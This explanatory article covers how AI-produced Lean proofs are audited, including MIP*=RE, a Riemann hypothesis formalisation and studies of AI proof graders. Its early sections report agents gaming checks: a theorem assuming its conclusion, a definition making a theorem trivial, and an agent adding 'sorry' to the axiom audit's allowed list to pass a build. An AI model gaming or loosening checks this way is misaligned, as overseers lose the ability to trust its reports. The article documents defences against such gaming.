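On 8 May the project rejected a change that would have removed the last placeholder by adding two unproved hypotheses to the main theorem. Over the next two days, one of the original paper's authors compared nine Lean statements with the paper and opened a task for every discrepancy. Restoring the correct statements was progress, even though it raised the number of placeholders from one to a peak of ten. The last placeholder disappeared on 23 May.

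### Shortcuts that Lean accepted

One early version of the main theorem assumed its own conclusion. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```lean
theorem main (Passes Conclusion : Prop)
    (h : Passes) (bridge : Conclusion) : Conclusion := bridge
```

The proof never uses the hypothesis that the provers pass the test. In the real code, the conclusion was inside a structure called `MainFormalBridgePackage`, which made it harder to see.

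Another shortcut was to choose a definition that made a theorem trivial. The paper proves that a certain sum over the edges of a graph equals a simpler matrix expression. An agent defined the sum as the simpler expression, so the two sides were equal by definition. A school-level equivalent would be the theorem that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*²:

```lean
def sumOfOdds (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n ^ 2
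theorem sumOfOdds_eq (n : ℕ) : sumOfOdds n = n ^ 2 := rfl
```

No odd numbers appear anywhere, although the name suggests a sum. In the MIP\*=RE project, a later stage needed the actual sum over edges, so it could not use the lemma.

An agent also proved a lemma about the wrong object. The paper starts with a quantum measurement and constructs a cleaner one close to it. The Lean version left out the closeness condition, so the agent could prove it with a trivial measurement on an unrelated one-dimensional space.

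None of these three shortcuts would have shown up in the axiom report.

### The checks and their gaps

Between mid-April and late May, Lu and colleagues added five checks for such problems:

- A scanner compares a theorem's hypotheses with its conclusion and flags those that look too similar.
- Another scanner looks for words such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions" in the Lean versions of the paper's results, because agents often used these names for unproved steps.
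- Maintainers accept a new helper structure only if a theorem constructs it, a theorem uses it, or an open task says what remains to be proved.
- An automatic audit collects the axioms beneath the monitored theorems and stops the build if it finds an unexpected one.
- A further program compares the blueprint's completion marks with the linked Lean declarations.

The axiom audit was a response to a mistake on 15 April, when the project merged a classical theorem without its proof. An automated tracker then found `sorryAx` among the theorem's axioms, and the maintainers reverted the change the same day. They later restated the unproved result as an explicit hypothesis, which kept it out of the axiom report but left it visible in the statement. The finished soundness theorem doesn't use that result.

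On 20 May an agent trying to repair a failing build weakened the audit. One lemma still contained a `sorry`, so the agent added `sorry` to the audit's lists of expected axioms to make the check pass. Another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later, and the project restored the lists and proved the lemma before merging. This is the only recorded case in the project of an agent loosening the axiom lists, but it shows why a prover should not be able to edit the rules that apply to its own work. The project already protected its review instructions this way, by loading them from the main version instead of from the agent's proposed change.

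Extra hypotheses are harder to check because some are legitimate. The finished theorem adds the hypothesis that a number *k* is greater than 0, which corrects an error in the paper. In another theorem, agents had also assumed bounds that the paper proves. The axiom report lists neither kind of addition, so someone has to compare them with the paper's argument to decide which are acceptable.

When Lu and colleagues ran the final name scanner on old versions of the code, it flagged 63 declarations in the 6 May version and none in versions from 11 May onwards. But the scanner only matches words, so a declaration could pass by being renamed rather than repaired. The project's instructions to agents explicitly said that renaming did not count as a repair.

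Once the checks could block a merge, they rarely did. Of 4,113 runs up to mid-July, 49 failed, 42 of them because of technical faults such as timeouts. Of the other seven failures, six came from blueprint entries marked as unfaithful and one from the name scanner. Agents and reviewers had caught most problems before this stage.

The finished proof went through four checks. Lean compiled the library, and an axiom audit showed that the main theorem depends only on the three standard axioms. Comparator matched the theorem to its statement in a standalone file, which also contains all the definitions the statement needs beyond Mathlib. One of the original paper's authors and the project team also read the statement and its definitions down to Lean's basic notions.

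### Errors in the published proof

Whenever the Lean code and the paper seemed to disagree, an agent or reviewer wrote a gap note. People then decided which of the two to change. Of the 25 notes, nine turned out not to be discrepancies, thirteen led to repairs in the formalisation, and three led to corrected theorem statements.

Some of the paper's mistakes were in its error bounds. One coefficient should have been 42 instead of 40, and a factor *km* should have been *k*²*m*. Neither mistake affects the final result, because a later bound is large enough to still hold with the corrected values.

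Another error was in the induction, which proves the theorem for one variable more at each step. The paper uses the inequality

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{100m}\right)(m^2+3) \le (m+1)^2$$

and justifies it by saying that *m* is at least 2. But the induction starts at *m* = 1, where the left side is 1.01 × 4 = 4.04 and the right side is 4. A sharper estimate elsewhere in the argument repairs the step.

Both corrections to the main theorem concern *k*, a parameter in its error bound. For polynomials in *m* variables with degree at most *d* in each, the paper requires *k* to be at least *md*, but the proof needs it to be at least 400*md*. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a typographical error.

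The condition that *k* be positive excludes an easily overlooked case in which the published statement is false. If *d* = 0, the paper's condition allows *k* = 0. The error bound contains the factor *k*², so it becomes 0, and the theorem then implies that some polynomial matches the provers' answers exactly. But the theorem also applies to provers who may fail the test every time, including provers who answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. A polynomial of degree 0 is constant, so it cannot match both answers.

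According to the third corrected statement, an incomplete measurement, whose outcomes may have total probability below 1, can be replaced with a complete one that has the same outcomes and probabilities. Read literally, this is not always possible, because if the incomplete measurement has only one outcome and gives it probability 0, a complete measurement would have to give that outcome probability 1.

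With these repairs, the theorem's conclusion and final error bound still hold. Lu and colleagues later improved the bound by raising one exponent from 1/40,000 to 1/8,192. Thomas Vidick has used their library to complete a Lean proof of MIP\*=RE.

### A second project with statement review

*A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (Chow, Liao and Qin, 2026) describes a similar division of labour on a larger scale. Richard Hamilton proved in 1982 that a closed, connected three-dimensional space with a certain kind of positive curvature also admits a geometry in which the curvature is constant, as on a sphere. The Lean release contains about 1.9 million lines. It follows a later route to the theorem, so it does not show whether Hamilton's original proof contains errors.

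The authors chose the route and the definitions, and agents worked downwards from the theorem. A parent proof had to compile from its proposed lemmas before agents proved them. Other agents, called refuters, looked for lemmas that were false, trivial or stronger than the available estimates could support. If a refuter claimed a counterexample in Lean, the coordinating agent ran it before anyone changed the statement.

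Chow and colleagues then examined the part of the proof that establishes the existence of Ricci flow, an equation that gradually changes a space's geometry. They found no hypothesis or structure that already contained the conclusion. But they found that a tempting description of the proof was wrong, because it attributed the result to a general existence theorem that is in the code but is not used in the final proof. Lean could not have found this mistake because the description was in prose.

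They also warn that a clean axiom report for one theorem doesn't rule out gaps in other theorems in the same repository. Anyone who wants to reuse another theorem needs a separate report for it.

### Which level of checking caught which error?

The table lists the main kinds of error where the records show what exposed them. All but the last come from the MIP\*=RE project. Each time runs from when the error was introduced to the first recorded warning.

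| Error | What exposed it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the published proof fails | Attempts to prove the step in Lean, followed by human judgement | Years after publication |
| A placeholder beneath a theorem | An automated issue tracker | Same day |
| A loosened list of permitted axioms | An audit of the agent's change | 14 minutes |
| A lemma about an unrelated object | An automated reviewer, although the change was still merged | Under 1 day |
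| A hypothesis containing the conclusion | Review of the statement | 0 days in one form, 31 in another |
| A definition that makes a theorem trivial | Automated review of the blueprint's marks | 29 days |
| A wrong description of the proof (Hamilton's theorem) | Human comparison with the code | Not recorded |

Problems with axioms and placeholders were found within a day. Errors in statements and definitions sometimes lasted a month, even though agents reviewed every change. These times come from a handful of documented cases, so they don't show how long such errors usually last or how many were never found.

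Better provers won't remove the need for statement review. Lu and colleagues used a language model and a keyword-based program to sort 21,651 review comments and reports. About 55 per cent mainly concerned the mathematics and its agreement with the paper. This figure is uncertain because, for one large group of comments, other models put only 37 per cent in that category, compared with 57 per cent under the original method. Even 37 per cent is a large share for something the kernel doesn't check.

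The plan provides another check, because a later proof that relies on a lemma will fail if the lemma is too weak. This happened with the lemma about the unrelated measurement. But the check works only if the later theorem is stated correctly. While the theorems above assumed their own conclusions, their proofs did not need the lemmas below, which probably helped some of the faulty lemmas go unnoticed.

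This also explains why the 29,500 intermediate theorems in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed so little human review. The final statement was already in Mathlib and the agents could not change it, so if an intermediate theorem had been too weak to support the proof, the proof would not have compiled. In the MIP\*=RE project, agents could edit the main theorem, and its meaning depended on definitions that agents had also written.

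## How was a proof of 17 million lines checked, and can anyone read it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper explaining the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct the next day, before anyone could fully explain how it works.

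IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces the communities' joint statement, in which they answer Kevin Buzzard's four questions. Buzzard published the questions eight days before the release, so nobody chose them to suit this proof. Much of the other evidence comes from a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran many of the checks.

### Is the statement right?

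When the real part of a complex number *s* is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

There is exactly one way to extend this function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every other zero has real part 1/2. Mathlib contains this claim as a definition:

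```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Lean requires the zeta function to have a value even at 1, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there and the definition excludes that point.

This definition comes from the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), not from Alpöge. The project also added to Mathlib a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. According to the joint statement, experts in Lean and in number theory have vetted the definition carefully.

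An auditor also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. Its construction in Mathlib is much longer than one line, but nobody needs to read it. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum above when the real part of *s* exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Together, these two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1.

Another test is to derive something that doesn't mention the zeta function at all. Write π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) for the integral of 1/log *t* from 0 to *x*, a standard estimate of that number. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that the Riemann hypothesis implies

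$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for } x \ge 2657.$$

For *x* = 10¹², the estimate can therefore be wrong by at most about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes. This bound also implies the Riemann hypothesis, so the two are equivalent, but a reader can understand the bound without complex analysis. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland ran tests of this general kind, checking whether the new proof could be used to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

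### Does the code compile?

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and its libraries that it uses, so that other people can compile it independently. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same export file of proof terms. Sutherland's group at MIT rebuilt it in isolation, and Xataka reports that their file was identical byte for byte.

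The identical files matter more than the number of people because they show that everyone was checking the same proof, so a result from one computer also applies to the copies on the others. A difference between files could have meant that a machine was faulty or that the code behaved differently depending on where it ran.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Members of the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They used two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of con-leche, to check that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement, so nothing in Alpöge's 175,187 files could have changed what `RiemannHypothesis` means.

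*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that both tools matched all five of the library's main theorems to their stated forms. The theorems include the original hypothesis and versions for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function except that each term 1/*nˢ* is multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the remainder when *n* is divided by a fixed number. The proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader families that mathematicians sometimes include in the "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

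The joint statement certifies only the Riemann hypothesis by name. Anyone relying on one of the other four theorems should check separately that its formal statement is faithful.

### Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

This question had become more pressing since July, when Lean's official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture. The communities ran many checkers on the exported file, where code hidden in the source could not interfere. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound.

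The table shows Sutherland's checks as of 22 November. The kernel replay result comes from unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the running times from Head Topics, and the list of unfinished runs from *Гипотеза Римана*.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Replay the modules through Lean's kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda, full export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
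| con-leche, full export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| lean4lean, module by module | All accepted, five of them on a second run |
| Official kernel, full export | Still running |
| End-to-end check | Still running |

The five modules that needed a second run had reached lean4lean's limit on the number of calculation steps. Sutherland raised the limit and they passed, so the first result was not evidence against the proof.

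The unfinished run of the official kernel is slightly puzzling, because the joint statement of 21 November lists that kernel among the programs that had checked the export. Presumably someone else's run had finished earlier. The delay hardly affects the verdict, since Lean's kernel had replayed every module and two other programs had accepted the whole export.

The running times are short partly because of the hardware. Nanoda used 80 threads, according to Xataka, so its time can't be compared with the Lean Kernel Arena's standardised figures.

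All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of something being wrong was approximately zero. That seems reasonable, because a false proof would have had to pass checks by several programs written in different languages, including two with correctness proofs. No one has found any sign that this happened.

### What Alpöge does not understand

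The audit so far covers the statement and the individual inferences, but Alpöge could supply only part of the plan that connects them. According to Mint (2026), he wrote in the note that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he had particularly limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions of many variables.

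By Alpöge's account, he started serious work on 6 October by applying existing methods. On 20 October he was trying an approach through the distribution of primes. He and Claude made the breakthrough on 15 November, when they combined several methods, and they reached the generalised version the next day. He says that he steered the research but that Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another. One of Claude's suggestions was to make the chain √*X* steps long, where *X* is a quantity in the argument. This shows a specialist where to look, but not why that length works. Alpöge also warned that some of his descriptions might need correcting, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

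The note is therefore weak evidence about how the proof works, even though it comes from the person who released it. A referee who gets stuck on an ordinary paper can ask the author what a step is for, but this author may have to work that out from the code.

Other mathematicians' first impressions concerned the proof's breadth. Tao said it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures connecting distant areas of mathematics. Filippo Nuccio's impression was that the code contains practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports both comments.

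### How long would a readable proof be?

Alpöge said that a written version would run to 250,000 pages. Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later explained that the number was a joke and that the Lean code contained a lot of obvious rubbish but did compile. The number is close to the length of the code itself, since 17.4 million lines would fill about 248,000 pages at 70 lines to a page.

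Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, thought mathematicians could reduce the proof to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines, 99.6 per cent shorter than the original. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it keeps the five main theorems and has passed independent computer checks. An auditor doesn't have to compare it with the long version, because the kernel checks the short proof on its own.

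Sernau's group also released a version meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines. Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives larger figures, with 113,000 lines for the compact version, including comments and blank lines, and 477,000 for the readable one. By either count, the readable version is about four times as long. The shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow, since merging steps and leaving out explanations saves lines.

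Meanwhile, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo was writing a guide to the mathematics, partly with the help of AI. The second version, dated 22 November, had 265 pages. A central step still depended on 13 hypotheses that the guide did not prove. By early December Rubinstein had published an analysis that explains the basic argument in 15 steps.

According to Root.cz, the main idea is to link the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, and to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. The simplest example of how these two properties conflict is a whole number *D* that is divisible by 2¹⁰⁰. Unless *D* is 0, its absolute value is at least 2¹⁰⁰, so showing that it is smaller than that proves that *D* is 0. In the proof, comparing divisibility with size eventually leads to estimates involving the exponent 1/2.

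This outline is also modest evidence that the proof is genuine. A proof that exploited a kernel bug would contain no mathematical idea that accounted for the result, and an expert trying to explain it would probably get stuck at the bug.

There are also much longer explanations: the rh-lean-roadmap project has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared 1,155. Both were available within two weeks of the release, and their lengths are close to the top of Saha's more optimistic range or somewhat beyond it. Readers can use either to follow the argument step by step and connect it with the formal proof. However, AI did much of the writing, and nobody has yet completed a full independent review.

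### Half a page for an expert

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a smaller example of how much a text can be shortened once a reader understands it. The hypothesis is that, for some number *c* below 1, no zero of the zeta function has real part greater than *c*. It is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis, which gives *c* = 1/2. OpenAI published a 49-page paper on the proof in October 2026. According to Superinteressante, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said a few weeks later that he had condensed the argument to half a page.

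Radziwiłł had also complained that OpenAI's papers on the subject were so badly written that any journal would reject them. The half page is presumably for specialists who can supply the standard steps themselves. A graduate student might need 20 pages, so the other 48½ pages were not necessarily padding. The half page identifies the part of the argument that an expert would not have guessed, which is what a proof plan should do.

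A proof can be short and still not explain its result. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerned polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The conjecture was that a second polynomial map must undo the first whenever a certain determinant, which measures how the first map stretches space near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere.

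In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Verifying it requires calculating the determinant and checking that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The calculation doesn't explain why such a map exists or how anyone might have thought of it. Tao worked on those questions partly in conversation with a chatbot, which also checked some of the calculations.

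Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales uses AI similarly when reading machine-written papers. He first asks a model for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details unaided. The second step is the important one for an audit, because a model's summary can be plausible but wrong. When no reader has the patience for that step, a formal check of the summary can partly replace it.

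### How to check a recovered plan

Suppose somebody explains the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by three main claims. To audit the explanation, one states each claim in Lean and then proves the theorem from them, in a file that cannot see the original proof:

```lean
import Mathlib
import Plan.Claims   -- definitions, and the statements Claim1, Claim2, Claim3

theorem rh_plan (h1 : Claim1) (h2 : Claim2) (h3 : Claim3) :
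    RiemannHypothesis := by
  …
```

The dots stand for a proof that the author of the plan has to write. A second file imports the plan together with one of the complete Lean proofs. If the theorems `claim1`, `claim2` and `claim3` prove the three claims, one more line finishes the job:

```lean
theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := rh_plan claim1 claim2 claim3
```

Keeping the files separate is essential. The Riemann hypothesis now has a formal proof, so in a file that imports that proof, `rh_plan` could cite the finished theorem and ignore the claims. If the first file imports only Mathlib and the statements, a short proof there has to use the claims, because Mathlib doesn't contain a proof of the hypothesis.

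The author could still cheat by making `Claim3` the Riemann hypothesis itself, perhaps in a disguised form, so an auditor has to read the claims and the definitions they use. The auditor can also delete one claim at a time and recompile the file. If the proof still compiles without `Claim2`, the plan doesn't need that claim.

This method suits the gaps in Rubinstein's guide. Someone could state each of the 13 hypotheses in Lean and look for it among the theorems in Alpöge's library or Sernau's shorter version. If it is there, the guide has one fewer gap. If a prover refutes it, the guide needs correcting, though the theorem is still proved. If it is true but would take new work to prove from the library, the guide probably follows a different route from the code at that point. The guide and the code would then need separate audits, as do OpenAI's paper and Lean code on the Navier–Stokes problem.

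Even a plan that passes every test may differ from the argument Claude found. It could still be a correct proof of the hypothesis, and it might be better than Claude's for someone who wants to understand the result.

Software for browsing such plans is improving. Naskręcki (2026) has built a website for proofs in arithmetic where readers can trace every dependency and inspect every tactic. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, has a prototype called Verso Blueprints that displays a project's dependency graph, and it plans to turn this into a dependable tool by February 2027. But a graph of the dependencies among 175,187 files would explain little, so somebody would still have to choose the 15 or so claims worth showing.

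### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

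According to Superinteressante's account of Tao's talk at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he had divided the work of mathematics into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. AI and Lean speed up the first two but cannot do the other three alone. Tao also thinks a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that forms when a person does the work. Someone who has spent months on a problem knows which approaches fail and why, and can tell the important steps from the technical ones.

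The practical argument for understanding a proof is that other people can reuse its ideas, which a certificate of correctness doesn't explain. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects a proof that people understand to fill in missing links between branches of mathematics and so serve as "something like a Rosetta Stone", IBTimes Australia reports.

A certified proof can be used immediately, even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume some version of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose one of them exists in Lean as `conditional`, with `RiemannHypothesis` as its only hypothesis. If `rh` is the proof of that hypothesis, then `conditional rh` proves the theorem's conclusion outright, and nobody has to understand either proof. Schoenfeld's bound on the number of primes is now unconditional in the same way. Results that assume the hypothesis for broader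 families of functions remain conditional.

Certification also helps mathematicians avoid spending time on incorrect proofs. Few mathematicians would spend months studying a 17-million-line argument without knowing that it was correct. In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura says that when strangers write to Tao claiming to have proved a conjecture, Tao tells them to check it in Lean first.

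Peter Scholze's experience suggests that certifying a proof can lead to understanding it. In 2020 Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, without fully understanding it, according to slides by the Lean FRO (2026). Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". But Scholze had written a paper and knew what he meant by it, so that project began with a plan of the proof, while Alpöge's readers have had to reconstruct one.

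Saha wanted to understand the proof so that mathematicians could extend it, but an extension arrived before the proof had a complete human-reviewed explanation. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had applied the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields, which are larger number systems built from the rational numbers. The extension took nine days. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and uses three additional axioms, which stand for published theorems. Someone still has to compare the axioms with those theorems, so the result is less secure than Alpöge's.

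Acceptance by the profession will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved.

At almost the same time as Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, also claims to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil says Masullo wrote it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it, but many experts are waiting before they give an opinion, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. People can read Masullo's argument, but it has no certificate, and members of the Lean community have begun to discuss how to formalise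 it.

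## How well can a proof written in ordinary language be audited?

Masullo's manuscript, like nearly all published mathematics, has to be formalised before a kernel can check it. Until then, an auditor has to rely on human readers, AI models that grade prose, or formal checks of individual steps.

The quality of a proof's writing is also a weaker sign of its correctness than it used to be. Tao told Live Science (*'Proof by intimidation'*) that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". In his view, AI-written proofs always look convincing, whether or not they are right.

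### Why checking a sample is not enough

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one of them is fatally wrong. An auditor who checks 50 steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The auditor would have to check 950 steps to have a 95 per cent chance. Even if ten steps are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate. If all 50 sampled steps are correct, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that less than 6 per cent of the proof's steps are wrong. That still leaves room for dozens of errors in the proof, and a single error can be enough to invalidate it. The referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof had this problem. They found that every assertion they checked was essentially correct, but they still couldn't certify the proof.

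An experienced referee does better by going straight to the steps where similar proofs tend to fail, but nobody can then calculate the chance that an error remains.

### Proofs designed for sampling

Random sampling can be made reliable, but it requires a different kind of text. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in 1992, implies that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a properly encoded proof. If the statement has no proof of the permitted length, the checker rejects any text at least half the time. Twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting such a text to less than one in a million.

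The encoding spreads the effect of each error over the whole text. A simplified version works like this:

1. The prover writes the formal proof as a string of 0s and 1s. The rules of the logic become equations between these bits, and the proof is correct if every equation holds.
2. The checker tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to select it. It adds up the selected equations, keeping track only of whether each side is odd or even. If all the equations hold, so does the sum. If any of them fail, the sum fails exactly half the time.
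3. Calculating the sum directly could mean reading much of the proof. The prover therefore supplies tables with the sum of every possible selection of bits, and of products of two bits, so that the checker can look up the entries it needs.
4. The prover might fill the tables with false entries. The checker tests this by picking two random entries and looking up a third that should be their sum. Further tests check that the tables belong to the same proof.

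For a proof of 1,000 bits, the first table alone would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The full theorem uses polynomials to get the same effect with a text of manageable length.

None of this works on a proof written in prose, because the first step is to encode the proof as equations, which requires exact rules. No equation corresponds to "the other case is similar". Anyone who can produce the encoding already has a complete formal proof, which an ordinary proof kernel can usually check in full.

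### How well do AI models grade proofs?

A model that writes proofs well can still be poor at grading them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50 per cent accurate at grading proofs from that competition.

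In a more detailed test, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions from 0 to 7, and AI models then marked the same solutions.

The agreement score is 1 for identical marks and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A difference of six marks counts 36 times as much as a difference of one. The two experts had an agreement score of 0.76 and were within one mark of each other on 85 per cent of the solutions. The table shows four models that were given a reference solution and the marking scheme.

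| Model | Agreement with experts | Average error in marks | Agreement using MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 |

Three of the four models were too generous. Ospanov and colleagues propose MABGrader, a method that makes the model argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly judge which argument is fairest. This helped all four models, but it needs a reference solution, which nobody has for a new theorem. No model in the study scored above 0.53 when it had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, which is the normal situation when auditing research mathematics.

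The study covers only six problems and does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

In *LemmaBench* (2026), a model judge accepted between 7 and 12.3 per cent of the proofs of research-level lemmas, depending on which model had written them. Experts then read 44 of the accepted proofs and found 67 to 83 per cent of them correct. The judge rejected other proofs over imprecise wording that a human reader would have ignored.

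When correct proofs are this rare, a quarter of the proofs a judge accepts can be wrong even if it accepts fewer than 3 per cent of the wrong ones. This result therefore doesn't mean that the judge accepted a sixth of all the wrong proofs.

### Checking a proof piece by piece

One remedy is to divide the proof into parts that a model can judge separately. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite the prose as a series of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language. In a fresh call, the model then checks each module, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. In another call, the model decides which of the reported faults matter.

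In one of their examples, an olympiad proof first shows that a set *S* of numbers can't contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} has the first property but not the second. The switch to a stronger claim is easy to miss in continuous prose, but it stands out when the module's premise has to be written out.

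Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model that read the whole proof and marked each step as right or wrong. On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 machine-written solutions to competition problems, both found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, the modular method found significantly more of the errors. Since both methods went step by step, the advantage seems to come more from explicit premises and short separate checks, especially in long papers.

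A model that expands a doubtful step may silently correct it, as can also happen in translation into Lean. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added an optional loop that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

*Theoria* (2026) also checks informal reasoning step by step, but on questions with short answers rather than proofs. Of the 105 answers it certified, 96 were correct under strict grading.

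### Finding an error and confirming it

Piecewise checking produces many suspected errors, and a grader that rejects every proof with a suspected error will reject good proofs. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore separate the search for errors from the decision about each one. Their system, OSVerify, works as follows:

1. It repeatedly splits the proof in two. For each piece, a model with the full proof in front of it lists possible errors.
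2. A second call examines one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. It does this several times for each suspicion.
3. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one suspicion received. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Nie and colleagues tested this on solutions whose correctness was known, using deliberately weak models to imitate problems at the edge of a grader's ability. The table shows the percentage of wrong solutions that each method caught while rejecting at most 5 per cent of correct ones, with gpt-oss-120b as the model. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research lemmas.

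| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole solution | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| A vote among many such verdicts | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second call | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means the only way to stay within the limit was to accept everything. Voting helps only up to a point, because repeating the same question doesn't help detect an error that the model consistently misses.

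These differences determine how much experts have to read. Let *p* be the share of candidate proofs that are correct, *c* the share of wrong proofs that the grader catches, and *f* the share of correct proofs that it wrongly rejects. For each correct proof they receive, the experts have to read on average

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p\,(1-f)}$$

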